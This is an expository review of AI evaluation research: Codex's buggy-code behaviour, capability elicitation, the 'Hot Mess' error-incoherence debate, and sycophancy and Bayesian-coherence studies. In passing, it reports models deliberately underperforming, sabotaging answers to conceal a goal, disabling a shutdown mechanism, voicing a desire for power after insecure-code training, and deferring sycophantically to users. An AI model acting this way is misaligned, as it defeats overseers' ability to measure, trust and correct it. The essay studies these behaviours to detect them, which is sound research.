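Codex's performance after correct examples shows that it could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little training would teach Codex to recognize the instruction to write correct code, but they did not report trying this.

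Another objection is that the buggy examples may have left the model unable to write good code, since a model can do badly on a prompt simply because it is unlike anything in its training. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor because public code is full of bugs like the ones they used, such as single-character typing errors. The fact that the gap widens as models grow also counts against the objection, since larger models should be harder to confuse. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah suggested that larger models are better at recognizing that buggy code tends to follow buggy code.

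The objection is stronger when the bug is in the code that the model has to finish. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four models on half-written programs. They solved 41.1–54.9% of the problems on one benchmark when the existing half was sound, but only 0.5–3.1% when it contained a potential bug. They solved 3.9–9.3% when they started from nothing, so they would have done better to ignore the buggy half. But a model that notices the bug may still be unable to work around it, because good code rarely contains such workarounds. Codex's task was easier in this respect because the bugs were in separate examples, which didn't prevent a correct solution to the new problem.

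The running-total experiment provides more recent evidence that a model can keep an ability despite errors in its prompt. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that earlier errors stop doing harm when models use their thinking mode, so the models can still add correctly after a series of wrong totals if they reason first. This is only indirect evidence about Codex, which had no thinking mode.

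### Misaligned with whom?

Some readers objected to calling Codex misaligned. A commenter on the Alignment Newsletter argued that a model trained to find the most probable continuation is behaving as intended when it continues buggy code with more bugs. Shah replied that he cares whether the model solves his problem, not what it was trained for. The two positions are compatible, because Codex can do well at its training objective and still not solve the user's problem.

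Researchers know that Codex was trained to predict text, so the Codex experiment provides more information about what the model is doing than a goal-directedness score does. The effect grew with model size, as the superstitions in *TruthfulQA* did, which suggests that the model was predicting text. In the block experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro was misaligned by the Codex criterion when it skipped measurements that it could have taken and had noted it probably should take, but nothing in those experiments shows what other objective, if any, it was pursuing.

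Commenters on *Call for research on evaluating alignment funding advice*, a post by one of the Codex researchers, also pointed out that users may want code to be short and clear as well as correct, so a model that does worse on one of these may be making a reasonable trade-off. This matters little for Codex, as few users would accept a wrong answer in exchange for shorter code.

The other problem is with inferring a capability from success at a harder task that seems to require it. An observer who sees only the model's outputs cannot be sure that the model did the harder task in the expected way. The post's author replied that some assumptions about the inside of the model are necessary, and that a model might use knowledge in its plans without being able to express it in an answer. People also have knowledge that they can use but cannot express.

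### Finding out what a model can do

Both methods depend on a good estimate of what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic tests of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only one test configuration unless it states how the researchers tried to bring those capabilities out. For example, the language model DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out even four steps of Sinha and colleagues' running total in a single turn without written reasoning.

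*Elicitation* means bringing out a model's capabilities. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes two common approaches. One is to write good prompts for a *helpful-only* model, and often to give it tools. Developers train this kind of model to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, and they can use the same model to test many capabilities. The other is to *fine-tune* a model, or train it further, on the particular task.

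Another way to look for hidden ability is to give a model many attempts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models trained only to predict text can match or beat versions with further training if they get enough attempts at each problem. But producing a right answer among many wrong ones is different from being able to give it when asked. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, it solved 77.5% when researchers used tests to find a working program, but only 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. Most of the improvement therefore depended on tests that the model did not have, so using 77.5% as the model's own best would exaggerate its unused ability.

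Fine-tuning has a related problem, because it may teach a new skill instead of revealing an old one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden capability and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning. They propose to distinguish them by how much the model has to learn from the training examples:

excess description length = Σ (penalty on each example when the model first sees it − average penalty on new examples after training)

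The penalty is the same one that language models receive when they predict text. Suppose two models start by guessing at random on yes-or-no questions, for a penalty of 1 bit per question, and both reach 0.1 bits after training on 1,000 examples. If the first model's penalties are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.3 on the first four examples and 0.1 from then on, its total penalty above 0.1 bits per example is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.4 bits. If the second model's penalty falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, its total is about 450 bits. The first model probably had the skill already and only needed to learn when to use it, while the second had to learn much more.

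*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and finds that bringing out an existing capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. A single example can sometimes bring out a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, the numbers that training sets, recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few parameters can hardly store a complex new skill, though they might store a simple rule or the right format for an answer.

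If a model deliberately underperformed on the simpler tasks, its measured ability would be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. *The Elicitation Game* tests how well elicitation methods find hidden abilities by training models to reveal a capability only when the prompt contains a password. Because the researchers know what each model can do, they can check how much of that capability a method recovers without the password. Prompting is sometimes enough, but fine-tuning is generally more reliable.

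Fine-tuning, which Everitt and colleagues did not study systematically but left for future work, could also help show whether the block-building models had trouble combining their skills. Researchers could train a model on a few examples of the whole task and see whether its towers reach the height expected from its separate skills. If a handful of examples were enough, the model could probably combine its skills already and had not been doing so. If it needed thousands, the low score would more likely reflect a missing ability, and a better benchmark for the original model would be lower than the one from the simulation.

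## Do consistent errors show a wrong objective and scattered errors a lack of skill?

Estimating the best a model can do takes many separate tests. It is simpler to give the model the same task many times and see whether it makes the same error each time. The agent that learned to run right makes the same error whenever the coin is elsewhere, while an agent that has lost its skill may die in one attempt and get stuck in the next. If other systems are similar, consistent errors suggest a wrong objective and scattered errors suggest a lack of skill.

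Alexander Hägele and colleagues built a measure on this idea in *The Hot Mess of AI*, and their results led them to expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents. The measure is useful for describing errors but much less reliable for explaining them, because a system that misunderstands something can err as consistently as one with the wrong goal, and a system with the wrong goal may err only occasionally.

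### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide a system's average squared error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the system's average output is from the right one, and *variance* is how widely its outputs spread around their average. Researchers usually estimate the two by retraining a system many times. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model many times on the same tasks. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*:

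error-incoherence = total variance / total error

The ratio is 0 if the model gives the same wrong output every time, and 1 if its average output is right, so that every error is a deviation from that average.

For example, suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and each version scores 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails. The right output is always 1.

| Versions that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
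|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The models in the first and last rows are equally variable, since each departs from its usual result three times, but the ratio is nine times as high for the better model. With a single pass-or-fail test, the ratio always equals the pass rate. A high ratio therefore means only that a model's errors are exceptions to what it usually does, not that the model is erratic.

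### Longer reasoning and scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on tasks with known answers:

- **Multiple choice:** GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge.
- **Coding:** SWE-Bench, in which agents try to fix 500 real software problems and automatic tests check the results.
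- **Safety:** Questions about how the model would behave, such as whether it would let people disconnect it. The researchers count one of the answers as the safe one.

They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they put ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three answers with each, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples.

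In all these tasks, errors were more scattered on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since models tend to reason longer about hard questions, the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Coding runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

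The link between the ratio and accuracy doesn't explain this result. Models were less accurate on questions where they reasoned longer, and lower accuracy would normally lower the ratio. In the comparison within each question, accuracy hardly differed.

It is less clear that long reasoning causes the scatter. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can, which would be a property of the questions rather than the models. A model may also reason longer in attempts where it is already uncertain which answer is right. When Hägele and colleagues raised the limit on reasoning, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning scattered the answers, a higher limit should have increased error-incoherence. The researchers suggest that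 a higher limit helps a model go back and correct its mistakes.

The correlation has held up well. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, rejects most of the paper's conclusions but accepts that the paper could honestly have reported this correlation.

Scattered errors are easier to correct than consistent ones, whatever their cause. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions in groups, bias stayed the same but variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging 32 answers removes about 97% of the variance. Averaging is little help when an agent has already taken an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a file.

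### Does scale make errors more scattered?

The effect of model size on how scattered errors are varies across experiments. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less scattered on easy MMLU questions but at least as scattered as those of smaller models on the hardest questions. Errors on the hardest questions also became more scattered with size in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. The paper's abstract emphasizes that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM objected that in most of the experiments, errors became less scattered with size or stayed the same.

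Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of its three main comparisons show a robust rise in error-incoherence with intelligence. One is a survey in which 11 people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organizations by either intelligence or coherence. In the other, the researchers trained tiny networks to imitate a simple mathematical procedure. Neither tests an existing language model. He concluded, more cautiously than the abstract, that the relationship is complex and that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less scattered.

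Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-examined the multiple-choice results. They showed that when each answer is a single letter, the published measure is approximately

error-incoherence ≈ share of answers that differ from the most common one / share of answers that are wrong

They then made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original code. In the table, A is the correct answer.

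| A | B | C | Answers that differ from the most common one | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 11% | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 11% | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 56% | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 67% | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence score, higher than a model that spreads its answers evenly. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets a low score. These scores follow from the definition, because the first model's only error is an exception to its usual answer, but "incoherent" is an odd description of a model that is right so often.

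When researchers add up errors across many questions, the ratio can rise just because a model improves. Suppose two models answer ten questions ten times each. The smaller model always gives the same wrong answer to four questions and gets each of the others right eight times. It makes 52 errors, of which 12 are exceptions to its usual answer, so its ratio is 12/52, or 0.23. The larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question and gets each of the others right nine times. It makes 19 errors, of which 9 are exceptions, so its ratio is 9/19, or 0.47. The larger model's ratio is twice as high even though it departs from its usual answer less often.

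Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions:

- the entropy of the answers, which is higher when a model spreads them more evenly over the options
- how often two answers to the same question disagree
- how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

All four fall from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, and the same happens on GPQA. Larger models' answers therefore contradict each other less on these tests.

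This doesn't refute the original finding, which concerns the make-up of the errors rather than their number, a distinction Sohl-Dickstein had drawn in his reply to RobertM. As models get larger, both kinds of error can become less common, with consistent errors falling faster on hard questions. But that is a much weaker claim than saying that AI becomes a "hot mess" as it becomes more intelligent. A co-author told RobertM that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The co-author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.

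### Ambiguity and indifference

Answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to skill, and Graham and colleagues discuss two. If a question is *ambiguous*, a model may adopt one reasonable reading in one attempt and another in the next. Their example is the models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving math problems. A model may also be *indifferent*, with no preference between the options. In one experiment, researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save and treated the results as preferences. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

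In an example from *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample when asked a question about disconnection. Either a wrong objective or a lack of skill could explain this. The only options were A and B, so a model with no settled view still had to pick one.

To exclude both causes as far as possible, Graham and colleagues collected 175 short, clear questions where a lot is at stake or one answer is plainly better. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Models answer in their own words, so they can say that a question is unclear or that they have no preference, and a model that says so every time counts as consistent. Each model answers each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorts the answers into groups, separating those that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of the groups:

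H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. H is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible. The quantity e^H converts the score to a number of equally common positions, so an even split between two positions counts as 2.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.06 on average, or about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on examples of insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. The standard models' low scores suggest that ambiguity and indifference caused some of the variation in earlier tests.

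These results provide little evidence about long reasoning, because the questions are short and the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it low in models that can do it. The researchers also acknowledge that the questions they considered clear-cut tend to be ones that developers train models to answer consistently. A model that gave the same bad advice every time would get a perfect score, since the test measures only contradictions.

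### Consistent errors without a wrong goal

Repeating a task can't distinguish a stable misconception from a wrong goal. Suppose a coding model has learned an old version of a software library and calls a function that no longer exists. It may do this in all 30 attempts, which gives an error-incoherence of 0, even though its goal is to write working code and it would succeed if given the current manual.

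In a similar objection, Kinne (2026) argues in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that a model can be consistently wrong about reality without pursuing a wrong goal. She calls the gradual form of this *epistemic drift* and warns that a drifting model would pass checks that measure only consistency. She gives no measurements of drift in language models, and she has founded a venture to detect it.

On questions of knowledge, the link between error patterns and their causes may even be reversed. If a model answers a question correctly eight times out of nine, its one error is probably a lapse rather than a lack of ability. But a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine may simply not know the right one.

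Weak skill also made errors more consistent in the experiment with tiny networks. Hägele and colleagues trained the networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface, then compared where they ended up from 4,096 starting points. Smaller networks followed the correct path for a while and then stalled, which reduced their variance. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, and the researchers concluded that networks learn the right objective before they become reliable at pursuing it.

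RobertM argues that the smaller networks were not aiming at anything different, so their bias came from a lack of ability. Sohl-Dickstein found this distinction confusing, because a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way. That is true, but added skill should have a different effect depending on whether the bias comes from a lack of ability or a different aim. If a network stalls on the way to the lowest point, a more skilled version should get closer to it, whereas if the network is heading for another point, a more skilled version should reach that wrong point more reliably.

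*The Hot Mess of AI* does divide bias further:

bias = deviation of the model's behavior from the training objective + deviation of the training objective from the intended one

Hägele and colleagues believe the second part was small in their tasks. They expect it to dominate as a model becomes more capable if developers train the model for the wrong thing, much as larger models were once more likely to repeat superstitions. A misgeneralized goal would appear in the first part, but so would a misconception or a lack of skill.

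### Scattered errors with a wrong goal

Training a model on bad behavior can produce scattered answers instead of answers that fit a single wrong goal. Earlier researchers found that training a model to write insecure code makes it misaligned in many other areas. When Graham and colleagues asked their version of such a model 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities. When they asked whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, it described a desire for power in one answer and a desire to improve the world in another.

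Some of this may reflect damaged skills, as the model's score on a set of math problems fell from 94% to 78%. But another model was inconsistent even though its math score didn't fall. It was trained on answers that were individually harmless but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It often said it was Hitler when asked "Who are you?", and was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" *Your model organisms might be fried* also finds that deliberately misaligned models have less coherent preferences and are worse at following instructions than the models they were made from.

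Narrow training may cause much of the scatter. Graham and colleagues trained two models on economics answers with a political slant, and both became less consistent. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary data, consistency returned to normal, although they tried this only a few times.

Mixed goals can also follow a pattern that looks random until someone finds what it depends on. The maze agent that sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner is an example, since a few distances predicted its choices fairly well. To look for such patterns in language models, Graham and colleagues asked 20 questions in three versions each. For instance, they asked whether sugar makes children hyperactive, either neutrally or with a claim that a pediatrician or a random blog says so. They then divided the spread of the answers:

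total spread = spread associated with the version + spread among answers to the same version

In models whose answers varied noticeably, the second part was several times as large as the first. Such cues therefore explain little of the scatter, but a cue that nobody varied could still explain more.

A competent system may vary its behavior on purpose. A commenter on RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in many games is to choose moves at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent.

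A system that hides its goal is harder still to recognize. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 29 times out of 30 and deliberately sabotages the remaining answer. Its only error is an exception to its usual answer, so its error-incoherence is 1, the same as if the error were accidental. A model that behaves well whenever researchers test it makes no errors to analyze.

Sohl-Dickstein argues that a deceptive system "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures" because it consistently achieves an outcome that nobody wanted. This is right if researchers measure that outcome, but a record of right and wrong answers may not show it. According to the paper's revised summary, the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

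Scattered errors are still some evidence against the idea that a system is competently pursuing a wrong goal. Another commenter on RobertM's post argues that a system that knows how to achieve its goal will usually take the best action every time. A system that picked a new goal at random for each attempt would risk undoing its own work whenever it lost track of what it had been doing.

To learn what caused a scattered error, researchers can change the conditions and repeat the task. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes two such tests but reports no results from them. In the first, researchers repeat the relevant information just before the model decides, which should prevent the error if the model had lost track of that information. In the second, they give the model a way to ask for more information, which should help if it had acted without checking. The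 post attributes any remaining errors to badly calibrated values. But a model may have all the information and still lack the skill to use it, so researchers would need to check separately that it can do the task.

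## How can errors be judged when the right answer is unknown?

Measuring accuracy or bias requires knowing the right answer. Nobody knows it yet for a forecast about 2028, and people may never agree on it for a moral question. Researchers can still check whether a model's answers are *coherent*, meaning that together they follow the rules of probability. The benchmark is what the model should conclude from its own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

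Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal. It also estimates that a friendly message arrives in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. Bayes' rule, which ideal observers in perception research also follow, determines what the model should believe after such a message:

P(deal | message) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.67

If the model answers 0.90 instead, it contradicts its own estimates, and this is true even if the deal goes through.

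### Three versions of the same question

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used this standard to study *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users more than the evidence warrants. A model that changes its answer when a user states an opinion may be trying to please, but it may also be treating the opinion as evidence. To separate the two, the researchers asked for the same probability in three conditions:

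- **Neutral:** The model sees some evidence and no opinions.
- **Third party:** The prompt adds that a named person believes the outcome will occur.
- **User:** The prompt says "I believe" instead of naming someone else.

The difference between the last two conditions shows how much extra weight the model gives to the user. The difference may understate sycophancy, because a user who cites only one person's opinion may seem to share it.

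The first of their two metrics measures how far the model moves:

log-odds change = ln[p after / (1 − p after)] − ln[p before / (1 − p before)]

The second measures whether the move makes the model less coherent. It is the change in the typical distance (the root mean square error) between the model's answers and the ones its own estimates imply. In the negotiation example, where the implied answer is 0.67, two models might respond to a user's opinion like this:

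| | Neutral answer | Answer after the user's opinion | Log-odds change | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Both models move toward the user's opinion. Model A's answer gets worse, while model B's gets closer to the right answer for the wrong reason. Model B had responded too little to the friendly message, and the user's opinion happened to offset that error.

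### What BASIL found

The tasks were to predict how a conversation would end, judge whether an action in a story was moral, and judge whether a behavior was acceptable in a given country. All six models in the main comparison moved further toward an opinion when it was the user's than when it was a third party's. The average extra shift in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama 3.2 model. These shifts would move a model from 50% to 52% and 76%, respectively. About four-fifths of GPT-4o mini's total shift appeared even when the opinion was a third party's.

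The effect on coherence was smaller and less consistent. From the neutral to the user condition, the average error rose in four models and fell in two, by at most 0.06. The models' errors were already between 0.20 and 0.45 in the neutral condition, so most of their incoherence was not caused by anyone's opinion.

Atwell and colleagues then separated cases where a model had moved too far on the evidence from cases where it had not moved far enough. Sycophancy generally increased error in the first group and reduced it in the second. The first result is true by definition, because an answer that is already too high can only get worse by rising. But the split explains how strong sycophancy can leave the average error almost unchanged.

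The researchers also trained the smallest Llama model on its most coherent answers, which reduced both its error and its total shift toward the user's opinion. The model largely stopped favoring the user over other people. The extra shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, partly because the shift for third parties rose from about zero to 0.66.

All these figures depend on how researchers obtain the probability. When they asked how many times out of ten the model would predict the outcome, instead of asking for a percentage, the average error in the neutral condition rose from 0.31 to 0.43. Averaging five sampled answers reduced the smallest Llama model's extra shift from 1.16 to 0.35. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's reported confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is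 right. Atwell and colleagues treat the stated probabilities as behavior and make no claim about what the model believes. Stated probabilities are enough to show that a model's advice is inconsistent, but not that the model reasons badly.

### When an opinion is evidence

BASIL's implied answer leaves out the user's opinion, so it counts any adjustment for a well-informed user's opinion as a departure from the ideal. Suppose the user in the negotiation example is right 70% of the time, whichever outcome they predict. The odds of a deal after the friendly message are 2 to 1, and the user's prediction of a deal should multiply them by 0.7/0.3, which makes the best answer 0.82. Model A's answer of 0.90 is then only 0.08 too high, while model B's 0.65, which looked almost perfect, is 0.17 too low.

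Users may also know more than third parties. Someone asking about a negotiation may have taken part in it, and someone asking about local manners may live in the area. A model that trusts such a user more than a third party could be reasoning well, but BASIL would still classify the difference as sycophancy.

In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) tried to remove this ambiguity by choosing 349 claims about which users are unlikely to have evidence the model lacks. One is that daily social media use increases teenagers' anxiety and depression by more than a certain amount. They varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each claim, discarded prompts that contained new evidence, and had other models estimate how much support for the claim each prompt and answer expressed. The score is 100 times the slope of the model's log odds against the user's.

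In ordinary conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 1 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. At a score of 28, a model's belief might rise from 40% to 60% when the user's apparent belief rises from 20% to 80%. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, even though the researchers kept only tasks where the truth seemed to matter. Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. When one user asked for a sign with an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one. The models could therefore do what the user asked without endorsing the claim.

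When Botas and colleagues used different judges, the rankings stayed stable but the size of the scores changed. They point out that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well, since it would ignore both unsupported opinions and sound evidence.

### Overreacting to disagreement

Another way to deal with the ambiguity is to tell the model exactly how reliable an opinion is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then gave the models advice from a fictional second model and told them its accuracy, so the researchers could choose both the advice and the accuracy.

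The study mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. An ideal observer would start from that confidence and update it using the adviser's stated accuracy. If the model were 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed, its confidence should fall to 63%.

Gemma overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.58 on average. In this example, a drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 37%, so it would change its answer. It weighted supporting advice almost correctly, at 1.095 times the ideal. The confidence below which it usually switched was also far too high:

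| Stated accuracy of the opposing adviser | Ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question gives no information. Some of the switching was random, since Gemma sometimes changed its answer even when it received no advice.

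These results come from trials in which the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it. When Gemma was shown that answer, it changed its answer in 13.1% of all trials, compared with 32.5% when the answer was hidden. Seeing its first answer also made it more confident when there was no advice, although that answer was not new evidence. On easy questions about even numbers, Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as its own, so it was not simply copying what it saw.

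Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o also stuck with visible answers and overweighted opposing advice. Both biases look more like faults in weighing evidence than a desire to please the user, since the advice came from another model and the user expressed no preference.

### Pleasing the user or trusting the prompt?

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) extend this explanation to sycophancy about facts. *In-context updating* means revising an answer in response to information in the prompt. They gave four frontier models questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim in favor of a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source. When the user and such a source supported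 different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's answer.

The researchers also tested whether the models were seeking the user's approval. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases, which is evidence against a goal of pleasing the user. But in both cases the researchers also told the models that their score depended only on being correct, which could have suppressed approval-seeking even when the user would see the answer. A habit learned by seeking approval could also persist when there is no one to please, much as the agent in the coin game kept running right when the coin was elsewhere.

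Reducing sycophancy can also lead models to reject good corrections. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet. A test of sycophancy alone would favor Opus without counting the good corrections it rejected. Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy also made models less responsive to trustworthy sources.

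Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models. They used only examples of sycophancy to select 1,000 of each model's billions of weights, then set those weights to zero. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and phrasings, while general abilities stayed about the same. But the models also became less likely to accept information from experts, reference works and tools, even when it would have corrected a mistake.

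When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of trustworthy sources, about a third of the weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with different examples. The two behaviors therefore share only some of their weights. The rest could include a separate tendency to favor users. That would explain why the models followed users more than neutral third parties, though the models may also treat users as better informed.

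### Checking answers nobody can verify

Checking for coherence is especially useful when a model may know more than its evaluators. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested models with rules that link the answers to several questions. If the answers break a rule, at least one must be wrong, although the check does not show which.

The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. Mirroring or rotating certain positions doesn't change who should win, but in rare cases it dramatically changed the program's estimate. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo made bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it denied bail to a suspect but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

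The chess errors look like limits on skill. When Leela searched eight times as many positions, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program competently pursuing a different objective would have no obvious reason to become more consistent about mirrored boards as it searched more. The bail errors are harder to attribute to limited skill because the researchers did not test whether more computation or better instructions would remove them.

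*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten checks for forecasts and a common way to score violations, based on the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. For example, if the model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, the trader can bet against both at 40 cents each. At least one bet pays a dollar, so the trader makes at least 20 cents whoever wins. The researchers calculate the guaranteed profit using a more elaborate market that works on the same principle.

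Some checks were good guides to accuracy. One requires that

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

Violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 on the prediction-market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The relationship may arise partly because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting.

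Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the trader's profit. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question is useless, yet it passes several of the checks. So although violations are good evidence of error, passing the checks is only weak evidence of skill.

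*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses only a model's belief before and after it reasons about a question. A coherent reasoner should not be able to predict which way its belief will move, because if it expected to become more confident, it should be more confident already. The score is the slope of the change in belief against the initial belief. If a model tends to move from 80% to 90% and from 20% to 10%, the slope is 0.33, which suggests it is reinforcing its first impression.

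He and colleagues found positive slopes across many models when the models forecast events, discussed contested opinions and predicted which academic papers a conference would accept. A coherent model with overly cautious first guesses could also have a positive slope, since good evidence would usually move those guesses further in the same direction. But higher scores went with less accurate forecasts, so caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

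### Do larger models update more coherently?

Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo on simple rules but hardly better at following Bayes' rule. The probabilities given for an event and its opposite should sum to 100%, but they missed by more than 20 percentage points in 11% of GPT-4's answers and 53% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. GPT-4 seriously violated Bayes' rule in 59% of cases, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

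Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found a clearer improvement with size in models trained only to predict text. They calculated how far each piece of evidence should shift a model's beliefs, given the model's own likelihoods, and correlated this with how far the beliefs actually shifted. This correlation, the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*, rose steadily with size in five model families. The coefficient's correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.906.

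However, a model that always moved half as far as it should would have a perfect coefficient. All the models moved too little, and Imran and colleagues report slopes below 0.5 for both the smaller and larger models in each family. The largest model, with about 15 billion parameters, moved in the right direction only 76% of the time. Imran and colleagues suggest that Fluri and colleagues saw less improvement because their measure is based on the size of errors and may penalize more confident models.

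Larger models in these experiments matched their updates to the evidence better but were still far from ideal. Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice doesn't contradict this, because the experiments used different kinds of evidence and Gemma had further training after learning to predict text.

### Coherent but wrong

A reasoner can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still be misled about where its evidence comes from. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this for a person who asks a chatbot to help test an idea. If the chatbot picks examples that fit the idea and the person treats them as a fair sample, each example makes the person more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

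In a test of this prediction, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "add 2 each time". When a chatbot gave random examples that fit the true rule, 29.5% of people found it. When an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 chose the examples, 5.9% did. A coherence check could miss the error of someone who settled on a narrower rule, because that person's beliefs could still be consistent with each other.

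Coherence is a property of a model's beliefs, so it doesn't reveal the model's objective. A model with a hidden objective of making a negotiation fail could make perfectly coherent forecasts and use them to choose the message most likely to ruin it. Imran and colleagues warn that better updating could make a system with bad preferences more dangerous, since the system would pursue those preferences more effectively.

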